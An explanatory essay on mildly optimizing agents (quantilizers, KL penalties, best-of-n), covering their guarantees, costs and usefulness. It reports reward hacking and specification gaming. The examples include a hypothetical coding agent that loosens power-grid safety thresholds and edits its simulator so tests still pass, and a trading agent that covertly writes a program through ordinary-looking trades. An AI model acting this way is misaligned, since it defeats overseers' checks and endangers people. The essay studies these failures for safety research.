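# Usefulness and competitive cost of mildly optimizing agents

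## What a mildly optimizing agent is and why its usefulness is in doubt

Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is a term from AI safety research for pursuing a goal well but, by design, not as hard as possible. The standard example, in the LessWrong wiki entry *Mild optimization*, is an agent whose job is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer stops once it has painted the car, whereas a maximizer keeps going because it can never be quite certain that the car is pink and can always use more energy and matter to raise the probability slightly. Developers of large language models already use a form of mild optimization when they train a model for higher reward and penalize it for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

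Requiring an agent to stay close to ordinary behavior may also prevent it from doing much that is out of the ordinary, which would limit its usefulness.

### Why hold an agent back

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward, and hope that a higher proxy reward means a higher true reward. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, lists cases where it did not. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

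*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical failure more serious than these. A utility company has a very capable coding agent maintain the software that runs its power grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the system triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

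Designers could fix that particular flaw, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many flaws to fix in advance, and they prove a version of this claim. An objective that is safe to maximize must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. That minimum grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes the agent needs because most particular outcomes turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, they imagine a minimum of millions or billions of terabytes. The proof makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others (or nothing outside a known cluster of similar ones), so it is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for estimating how much information is needed. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe,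 so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

Asking an agent for a "good enough" result does not stop it from optimizing too hard, so the limit has to apply to the optimizing itself. If the target is a 95% chance of a pink car, an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance also meets it, and so does building a second agent that maximizes. Telling the agent to keep its side effects low has a similar weakness, since it may then go to extremes to minimize them.

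### Three ways of staying near a base

Designers usually impose such a limit by having the agent start from and stay near a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions or outputs. It might describe what human professionals would do or what a pretrained language model would write. In language-model training, practitioners call it the reference model.

Suppose a grid operator's engineers would propose one of ten plans if asked how to cut outages, and the agent's proxy reward scores the plans from 1 to 10. The top-scoring plan, which engineers propose 1% of the time, loosens the safety thresholds. Its true reward is 100 points lower than its score because it risks a blackout, which the proxy leaves out. For the other nine plans, the score equals the true reward. The table gives the chance that each kind of agent picks each plan, in rounded percentages.

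| Plan's score | Base | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (loosens thresholds) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 16 | 25 |
| 7 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | under 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | under 1 | under 1 |
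| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Average score | 4.76 | 6.42 | 8.60 | 8.43 | 8.03 |
| Average true reward | 3.76 | 4.42 | −1.40 | −15.90 | −1.53 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 0.61 | 2.30 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

A quantilizer ranks the actions in its base distribution by a utility function, here the score, and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the top tenth of the base's probability, which here is exactly the top three plans, and chooses among them in their original proportions, so each becomes ten times as likely as before. In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base, and this limit is its ratio cap. At q = 1, the agent imitates the base. As q approaches zero, its choice narrows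 to the highest-scoring plan the base could produce.

A KL-penalized policy maximizes its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base. It is the average, over the outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the policy than under the base, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) offer a more intuitive reading in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The divergence is the amount of evidence that someone watching the policy act should expect to collect that they are watching the policy and not the base. This measure is appealing for safety because it is large when the policy often takes an action that the base almost never takes.

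Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that comes out best under this objective:

policy(x) = base(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 1, each extra point of score multiplies a plan's weight by about 2.7. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets out, the same objective covers two standard ways of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the reward reflects people's preferences, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it reflects whether an answer passes a check.

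Best-of-n needs no training. The system draws n samples from the base and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the same as the base, and a larger n increases both reward and drift. Researchers often quote the drift as log n − (n − 1)/n, which for ten samples is 1.40 nats, close to the exact 1.37 in the example. However, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a case where the gap between the formula and the true drift is unbounded. Best-of-n also has a ratio cap, since drawing n samples can make a plan at most n times as likely as it is under the base.

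Raising q or β keeps the agent closer to its base, which gives more protection but less reward. In the example, raising β from 1 to 5 lowers the average score from 8.43 to 5.64 and cuts the chance that the agent picks the threshold-loosening plan from 24% to under 3%.

Designers may be tempted to keep lowering q to get a higher score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the quantilizer's setting as a knob that will seem to improve performance while it raises risk, up to a failure that may be sudden. The table shows such a failure. Going from the base to q = 0.5 raises both the score and the true reward, but going on to q = 0.1 raises the score again while the true reward drops below zero. A designer who sees only the score gets no warning that overoptimization has begun.

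### What Taylor's guarantee leaves out

Taylor showed that the expected cost of using a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of using its base. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the limits as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound is attractive because it holds for every cost that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought of, so the grid operator does not need to know which plan is the dangerous one. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best available strategy with this guarantee.

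But the bound is relative to the base's own expected cost. The engineers' own proposals carry an expected hidden cost of one point, the 0.5-quantilizer's carry two and the 0.1-quantilizer's carry ten. If the base is not already very safe, ten times its cost may be intolerable, and the bound does not ensure that the extra reward will make up for it. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. An agent that quantilizes ten separate decisions at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times likelier than the base would. MIRI lists repeated games among the quantilizer's weaknesses, along with situations in which ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

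Carey adds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can badly overrate an action but can underrate one only slightly. If the proxy can badly underrate actions but overrate them only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or plain maximizing gives a better guarantee. If the errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee.

The KL penalty doesn't provide even this much, because it limits an average and leaves single actions uncapped. In the table, the KL-penalized policy has moved less far from the base than the 0.1-quantilizer has (1.62 nats against 2.30), yet it picks the dangerous plan more than twice as often. The mismatch can be far worse when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls off slowly. The proxy reward can then grow without limit even under a small KL constraint, a failure known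 as catastrophic Goodhart. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which restores a bound for a broad class of tails.

In practice, the base meant to be trustworthy is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people would do, and Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the model does not ensure staying close to the people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to leave some probability on actions the people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. An optimizer can find those actions and make them more likely. Simple strategies for collecting near-maximal reward are among the hardest for such a predictor to exclude, and more training data helps only extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor, but Cohen and colleagues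 also fine-tuned a real language model with a KL penalty and saw it exploit the same failure to rule out simple behavior. They call the result bad, though not catastrophic.

### Useful in what sense?

Even with a perfect base, a mildly optimizing agent may not be useful. If it only does things its base might plausibly have done, it may give its developer nothing they could not already get.

The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* takes a language model imitating a good person as the base. A single sample from that model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because the model gives both a low probability. Prompting for a more brilliant person helps, as does sampling many times and keeping the best answer, but each step moves toward outputs that nobody has grounds to trust. Reaching the top thousandth of the base by brute sampling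 also takes about a thousand draws per answer and provides only ten bits of selection, which the essay judges probably uncompetitive with training a bigger model for longer.

According to one reply to the essay, this is the wrong comparison. A quantilizer was meant to be safer than a system that optimizes hard, on tasks where a little filtering is enough, not safer than the model it samples from. That seems right, but it leaves the question of which tasks those are, and in answering it "useful" can mean at least three different things.

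The most modest standard is doing better than the base on average. A grid operator would pay well for an engineer who always worked at the level of their better days, and the 0.5-quantilizer in the example is roughly that. Marklund and colleagues prove that a similar improvement is possible in their setting, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy within that limit, optimized with a suitable KL penalty, beats the best policy chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward. The theorem doesn't quantify the gain, and a policy chosen without that knowledge is much easier to beat than a skilled engineer.

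Carey tested quantilizers using human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers beat the full optimizer on true reward in all three, but they did not always beat the base distribution, which was plain imitation of the demonstrations. They improved substantially on imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The networks were small and trained on at most a few thousand demonstrations, and Carey notes that a quantilizer learned from samples only approximates the ideal one.

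A more demanding sense of usefulness is doing what no human could. MIRI's announcement suggests that the agent could be more useful than a digitized human because its utility function steers it toward good outcomes "in novel ways". It also acknowledges that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of smarter-than-human AI. A ratio cap applies equally to brilliant and disastrous plans, so a discovery with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base distribution remains very unlikely at any moderate q.

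The most demanding sense of usefulness is doing enough to change the world's situation, for instance by making it much harder for anyone to build a catastrophic AI. An agent could fail this test completely and still be an excellent product. *Mild optimization* raises the worry that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given how things stand, a quantilizer would seem to aim for something short of them. Some writers go further and hold that any system weak enough to be safe is too weak to matter, but others dispute this.

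Whichever sense a developer has in mind, the limit puts the agent at a disadvantage against a rival without one. This disadvantage is usually called the alignment tax, which markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, defines as what a developer gives up in time, computing power or performance to have an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the expense of development and from delay before release. It suggests measuring lost performance in computing power, so a model that must always run best-of-2 to keep up with its unaligned version has a tax of 100%. A mildly optimizing agent loses some performance even when maximizing would be harmless. If the top-scoring plan for the grid had been a real improvement with no hidden harm, a maximizer would have collected 10 points every time, while the 0.5-quantilizer would still have averaged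 6.42.

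## How much a limited agent can achieve

A quantilizer can only do what its base already does sometimes, so its usefulness depends on how often the base succeeds. Suppose the grid operator wants a plan that would end outages permanently. Its engineers, who serve as the base, would propose a working plan with probability p and a plan that leads to catastrophe, whether or not it also works, with probability c. The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the engineers to choose any given plan, so its chance of success is at most p/q and its chance of catastrophe is at most c/q.

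Carey proves that the cap holds even for a plan on the edge of the top fraction, which the quantilizer keeps only in part. The five-point plan in the earlier table was such a plan. At q = 0.5, the cap allowed its probability to double from 20% to 40%, but it rose only to 30%. The quantilizer reaches the limit on success only if its score ranks the working plans above the flawed ones.

The table shows the limits when c is one in a billion, for a plan the engineers would find once in a million tries and for one they would find once in a trillion.

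| q | Success at most, if p = 10⁻⁶ | Success at most, if p = 10⁻¹² | Catastrophe at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 0.1% | no limit |
| 10⁻¹² | 100% | 100% | no limit |

For the one-in-a-million plan, q = 10⁻⁶ allows near-certain success with at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A larger q doesn't really reduce this risk if the operator keeps trying until a plan works. At q = 10⁻⁵, each attempt is ten times less risky but also ten times less likely to succeed, so the operator needs about ten attempts and faces the same 0.1% limit overall. For the one-in-a-trillion plan, no setting is good, because any q small enough to give a decent chance of success pushes the bound on catastrophe past 100%, where it guarantees nothing.

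### Catastrophe given success

An agent may still avoid disaster when the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose the score ranks every working plan above every other plan, and the operator sets q equal to p. The quantilizer then keeps exactly the working plans, in their original proportions, so it behaves like the base conditioned on success. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this distribution the filtered model and shows that, of all the policies that always succeed, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base. That divergence is −log p, or 13.8 nats for the one-in-a-million plan and 27.6 for the one-in-a-trillion plan.

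The risk of using this agent is the base's probability of catastrophe given success, meaning the share of working plans that are also catastrophic. For the one-in-a-million plan, this share can't exceed one in a thousand, even if every catastrophic plan works. For the one-in-a-trillion plan, it could be anything from zero to one, because catastrophes are a thousand times more likely than successes under the base. The risk then depends on how much the catastrophic and working plans overlap, which the choice of q doesn't affect.

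The overlap between effective plans and dangerous ones surely differs between tasks. A correct proof of a hard theorem is rare because it is hard to write, but that doesn't make it dangerous. Some ways of ending outages, however, involve taking control of a great deal of equipment. MIRI gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. There is also a general reason to expect some overlap, because if catastrophe requires competence, as Marklund and colleagues argue, then selecting the base's most competent plans also selects the ones most capable of great harm.

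*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a version of this problem for language models that predict text. When a user asks for something beyond what humans are likely to produce, a human becomes a less likely author of the text, and other authors become more likely, including a malign superintelligent AI. Suppose the base distribution gives a one-in-a-billion chance that such an AI wrote the text, half of the AI's texts would contain a working plan, and one in a trillion human texts would. Then about 499 out of 500 working plans come from the malign AI. If one in a million human texts would contain a working plan, the AI accounts for only about one working plan in 2,000. The prior chance of a malign author is the same in both cases, so the added danger comes from how far the request exceeds human ability.

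Measuring these probabilities is hard. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how anyone could estimate the expected error of a trusted distribution or choose an acceptable level of risk. Direct testing requires impractically many samples. Seeing no catastrophe in n samples gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, so supporting a c of one in a billion takes three billion clean samples. Showing that fewer than 1% of successes are catastrophic takes about 300 harmless successes, which means 300 million samples for the one-in-a-million plan and 300 trillion for the one-in-a-trillion plan. In practice, a developer would have to argue from the nature of the task.

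### Whether to quantilize at all

Carey's analysis helps in choosing q when the overlap is unknown. Carey splits true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part the proxy leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and the base's expected hidden loss is at most k, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. The quantilizers in the ten-plan example get exactly this minimum because all the hidden harm is in the top-scoring plan, which is the worst case.

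The same formula gives a rule for rare successes. Let a success have value 1 and a catastrophe value −L, so that k = cL. For any q between p and 1, the guarantee is (p − cL)/q. If p is larger than cL, the best setting is q = p, which guarantees 1 − cL/p. If p is smaller than cL, every setting has a negative guarantee, and the least bad is q = 1, which is plain imitation. For the one-in-a-million plan the break-even point is L = 1,000, so an operator who thinks a catastrophe is worse than losing a thousand successes should use plain imitation. For the one-in-a-trillion plan, quantilizing beats imitation only if a catastrophe is less than a thousandth as bad as a success is good. This is a worst-case rule, and an operator with good reason to believe that successes and catastrophes rarely overlap could reasonably ignore it.

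When hidden losses have a maximum but hidden benefits have no limit, Carey's guarantee for a full optimizer is the top proxy score minus the maximum loss, and the guarantee for an imitator is the base's average score minus k. So if the worst hidden flaw would do less harm than the task is worth, a developer whose base rarely succeeds may as well optimize fully. When hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, only an imitator has a guarantee, because any other agent might drop some ordinary habit whose value the proxy score leaves out.

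### Why a KL budget allows more

A KL budget is a limit on the agent's total divergence from its base. To find how much success it allows, sort all the plans into two groups, those that work and those that don't. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase KL divergence, so a policy that succeeds with probability s must have a divergence of at least

s·log(s/p) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

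Dymetman derives this expression for how far a policy must move from the base to reach a given success rate. A policy moves exactly this far if it keeps the base's proportions among the working plans and among the failures, and changes only the total probability of each group.

For the one-in-a-trillion plan, a divergence limit of 10 nats allows success about 39% of the time. The policy uses the full 27.6 nats only when it produces a working plan, and otherwise behaves like the base, which adds almost no divergence. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. It can make the working plans at most 22,000 times as likely, so its chance of success is at most about 2 in 100 million.

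The KL budget is equally loose for catastrophic plans. If a catastrophic plan has a base probability of one in a billion and the reward favors it, a budget of 10 nats lets the policy choose it about 52% of the time, while the quantilizer's limit is about 2 in 100,000. The KL budget is looser because a ratio cap of 1/q keeps KL divergence to at most log(1/q), but a KL budget doesn't cap the ratio. The difference is small when success is already common. For example, if the base succeeds one time in ten, both a quantilizer and a policy with a KL budget can succeed with certainty at 2.3 nats.

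*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a policy that behaves like its base except that it takes one rare action a fraction α of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the base is about α·log(α/b), where b is the action's probability under the base. Taking a one-in-a-trillion action 1% of the time gives a divergence of only about 0.23 nats. But some actions are so improbable that the divergence is large even if the policy rarely takes them. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that a reward model would overrate. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have given a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

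### What a KL penalty does to the odds

Developers more often set a penalty than a fixed budget. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula for the best KL-penalized policy multiplies the weight of every successful output by exp(1/β). Dymetman works out the resulting success rate, which comes to a simple rule about odds:

s/(1 − s) = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

The success rate reaches one half when β = 1/log((1 − p)/p), which is about 0.072 for the one-in-a-million plan and 0.036 for the one-in-a-trillion plan. Around this point the success rate is very sensitive to β. For the one-in-a-trillion plan, it is 0.05% at β = 0.05, about 7% at β = 0.04 and 99.7% at β = 0.03. A developer who lowers β gradually might therefore see no successes for a long time before the agent starts to succeed on almost every attempt.

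The right β also depends heavily on the base. Dymetman calculates that 90% success requires a β of about 0.23 if the base succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He recommends choosing a target success rate and deriving β from it.

Because this reward can't exceed 1, the penalty again imposes a ratio cap. The best policy never makes an output more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. At β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, and success on the one-in-a-trillion plan is again about 2 in 100 million, with almost no divergence. The cap holds only while β stays fixed. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which in effect turns the penalty into a budget.

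Changing the reward can also weaken the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for a system that is rewarded when at least one of k independent answers is right. That policy has the same form, but with β divided by k(1 − s)^(k−1), where s is its final success rate. This makes the penalty k times weaker on problems the policy still nearly always fails, and much stronger on problems it nearly always solves.

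In the ideal case, the penalty doesn't change the probability of catastrophe given success, because it leaves the proportions among successful outputs unchanged. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see a correct answer. That method can favor whichever correct answers were already common. In a small test with two equally rewarded regions, ordinary reinforcement learning kept both at every positive β, whereas self-distillation collapsed onto the one that was slightly more probable under the base model.

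Ordinary reinforcement learning can also collapse when the model can't represent the ideal policy. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols that count as correct if the first and last match, and a model that chooses the last symbol without access to the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three of them, whereas the base conditioned on success would have given about 49% to the other six. At β = 0.1 and below, the policy collapsed to a single correct sequence. A system that collapses to one way of succeeding is safer than the base conditioned on success if that way is harmless, but causes a catastrophe nearly every time if it is catastrophic.

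### The cost of finding rare successes

Even when an agent's limits allow a plan, the agent still has to find it. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q samples from the base and keep one of the best. Searching for the one-in-a-trillion plan this way takes about a trillion samples, or more than 31 years of computing at a thousand samples per second. Even then, there is only a 63% chance that at least one sample works. The same machine needs about 17 minutes for the one-in-a-million plan.

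Training can spread this cost over many later uses, but it can only reinforce successes it comes across. Reinforcement learning systems typically draw a small group of answers to each problem and reward the right ones. If the base succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 contains no success about 98% of the time. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) presents a model of how training changes success rates, in which some problems drift toward zero success when every answer in a group fails. Training in this model can also widen the differences between problems, so that success rates rise on easier problems and fall on those beyond a break-even difficulty, whereas the odds rule implies that they rise on every solvable problem. The exp(1/β) rule is therefore an upper limit, and real training may fall well short of it on the hard problems where superhuman performance would matter.

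A developer can avoid much of the sampling by asking the model for what they want, but the prompt also counts toward the limit on optimization. A short online note by Carey treats a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would have written that prompt. A distinctive twenty-word prompt might easily have a probability below 10⁻³⁰, which makes the guarantee very weak. The actual risk again depends on what the base distribution produces given the condition, which here is the prompt rather than success.

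### Limits on each step and on the whole plan

All these figures treat a plan as one choice. If the limit applies to each step separately, the agent can achieve much more. If the engineers get each step of a 40-step plan right half the time, they complete the whole plan about once in a trillion tries. An agent that quantilizes each step at q = 0.5 could complete it every time with only about 80 samples, provided it can score the steps separately. That is billions of times fewer samples than searching over whole plans would take, but the cap on the plan as a whole is now also about a trillion.

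Whether this is dangerous depends on how harm arises. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step, quantilizing each step separately keeps the expected total within 1/q times the base's. That bound can fail when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base, and another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the record as a program after a million trades. At q = 0.5 the agent can choose every trade freely, so it can write any program of that length without making a single trade that looks unusual.

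Cohen and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. Each 256-token conversation had a total KL budget. With 20 nats, the model used much of the budget early on to switch to saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Staying silent then used almost none of the budget, since the base model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the model switched only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the base model better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

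Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation while keeping the total KL budget the same, which lowered the budget per token. Empty replies stayed about as common with a total budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should watch total KL divergence, because a low per-token figure can hide a permanent change in behavior.

### Counting the limit in bits

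One can also express q in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick out a plan. A q of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits and a q of one in a trillion to about 40, the size of five characters of ordinary text. An early critic argued that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well, at any goal, as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits. The critic considered quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was not a satisfactory way to control it.

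The argument has to show that the quantilizer and the optimizer can match each other. There are about 2ⁿ strategies of at most n bits, so a base that picks strategies like random strings of bits chooses the best of them with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q set to that probability therefore finds that strategy or one equally good. Conversely, the optimizer can use a pseudorandom generator to define a long list of samples from the base. One of the first 2ⁿ or so will be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to specify its position, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to carry out the strategy there.

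That fixed number matters because twenty extra bits change q by a factor of about a million, which is the difference between the one-in-a-million plan and the one-in-a-trillion plan. We can't tell from an equivalence that ignores such constants whether a particular q is both safe and useful.

The argument also assumes that the base gives every short program a fair share of probability, but human engineers would almost never type in a random program. A strategy that takes 40 bits to write as code may therefore have a probability far below 2⁻⁴⁰ under a human base. The equivalence still holds if plan length is measured in a code based on the engineers' habits, with short descriptions for common plans and long ones for rare plans. But in that code, 40 bits cover only what the engineers would do at least once in a trillion tries, which is much less alarming than the best of all 40-bit programs.

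The critic has a stronger case when the base has learned to imitate people. The ideal predictor in Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives every program a weight based on its length, and data from before an unprecedented event provide no evidence against a program that acts normally until the event and pursues reward afterward. The KL budget needed for near-maximal reward then depends on the number of bits needed to describe the goal, the event and the level of reward, not on how long the agent keeps acting. A tight enough budget would still rule out such strategies. However, Cohen and colleagues accept that any limit that prevents radically inhuman behavior may also limit superhuman ability, and they aim for "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

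## Reward gained for each unit of divergence

The rare plans in the last section either worked or failed, but most scores that developers optimize, such as how helpful a reader would find an answer, vary by degree. For those scores, how much a limit on KL divergence lowers the average score depends on how much that average rises with each nat of divergence. Best-of-n is the easiest method to analyze because its divergence depends almost entirely on n.

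### What best-of-n achieves

Rank all possible outputs by score and describe each one by its percentile u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. For the best of n draws to land at u, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, so best-of-n makes an output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is under the base. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-n produces gives the KL formula quoted earlier:

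KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if draws never repeat or tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that it is otherwise an upper bound, and that it exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base's most likely output. If no output has more than a one-in-a-billion chance, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The error is much larger when the base often gives the same output. For questions like "What is the capital of France?", the formula is clearly too high even at n = 20. Once n is large enough to find the top-scoring output almost every time, the divergence levels off at log(1/p), where p is that output's probability under the base.

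The win rate measures how often a best-of-n answer outscores a single answer from the base. It is at most n/(n + 1), and equals that value if there are no ties. If we draw n + 1 answers from the base and set one aside as the single answer, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best is among the other n with probability n/(n + 1). Without ties, ten draws give a win rate of 91% and a divergence of 1.4 nats from the base. Going to 1,000 draws adds another 4.5 nats of divergence but raises the win rate by only nine percentage points.

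The same paper analyzes a system that draws answers until one's score passes a threshold. This system is a quantilizer, with q equal to the chance that a single draw passes. Its divergence is log(1/q) and its win rate is 1 − q/2, so at q = 0.1 it wins 95% of the time at 2.30 nats. Best-of-26 has the same divergence and wins 96.3% of the time. The quantilizer wins slightly less often, but it needs ten draws on average instead of 26, and its ratio cap is 10 instead of 26.

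### The most that any policy can gain

Win rates don't measure how much better the winning answers are. If scores under the base follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It starts from a standard inequality: for any function f of the output, the policy's average f is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the base's average of exp(f). Let f be t times the amount by which an output's score exceeds the base's average, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the logarithm then equals t²σ²/2, so

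t × gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives an upper limit on the gain for every t. The lowest of these limits, at t = √(2·KL)/σ, is σ√(2·KL).

The ideal KL-penalized policy reaches this ceiling. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(score/β) shifts it toward higher scores without changing its shape. A shift of g standard deviations gives a divergence of g²/2 nats, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

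The table compares best-of-n with the ceiling. Gains are in standard deviations.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate | Average gain | Ceiling at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 99.9999% | 4.86 | 5.06 |

With 1,000 draws, best-of-n gains about 3.2 standard deviations at a divergence of 5.9 nats, while the best possible policy with that divergence would gain 3.4. The 0.1-quantilizer falls further short of the best possible gain. At 2.30 nats, it gains 1.75 standard deviations, while best-of-26 gains 1.98 and the best possible policy would gain 2.15.

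A similar ceiling applies to any reward between zero and a maximum R. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show that the gain is at most R√(KL/2). This limit reaches R at 2 nats, and no gain can exceed R, so the limit is informative only below 2 nats.

### Why training can go further than sampling

A gain of ten standard deviations requires 50 nats of divergence. Sampling can't provide it, because only about one output in 10²³ scores that high. At a thousand samples per second, finding one would take trillions of years.

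Training can reach the same gain without ever sampling such an output. For example, suppose an answer consists of 500 independent choices, each of which the base gets right half the time, and is scored by the number of right choices. The base averages 250, and an answer ten standard deviations better has about 362 right. A policy that gets each choice right 72% of the time averages 360, yet diverges from the base by only 0.1 nats per choice, or 50 nats in total. Answers with slightly more right choices than usual are common, so training can often reward them.

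Training can also run in rounds, with each round's policy used as the reference model for the next. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that T ideal rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/T. If scores are normal with σ = 1, a round with β = 1 raises the average by one standard deviation and produces a policy that diverges from that round's reference model by 0.5 nats. Each round needs only outputs about one standard deviation above the current average, and about one output in six scores that high. Ten rounds raise the average by the full ten standard deviations.

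The rounds' separate divergences add up to 5 nats, but the final policy is 50 nats from the original base, so a developer who measures KL only from the latest reference would underestimate the drift by a factor of ten. Developers still have a reason to update the reference regularly. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments, a math-solving model averaged 46.6 across five benchmarks with a regularly updated reference and 33.0 with a fixed one.

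### The tilted optimum and its approximations

The ideal KL-penalized policy, often called the exponentially tilted policy, weights each output by exp(score/β). It gives the highest average score for its divergence, whether or not scores are normally distributed. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that each KL budget has exactly one best policy and that it has this form. The paper also shows that any other policy within the budget whose average reward is lower by ε is at most ε/β nats away from the tilted one. Different methods that come close to the best possible reward must therefore behave similarly.

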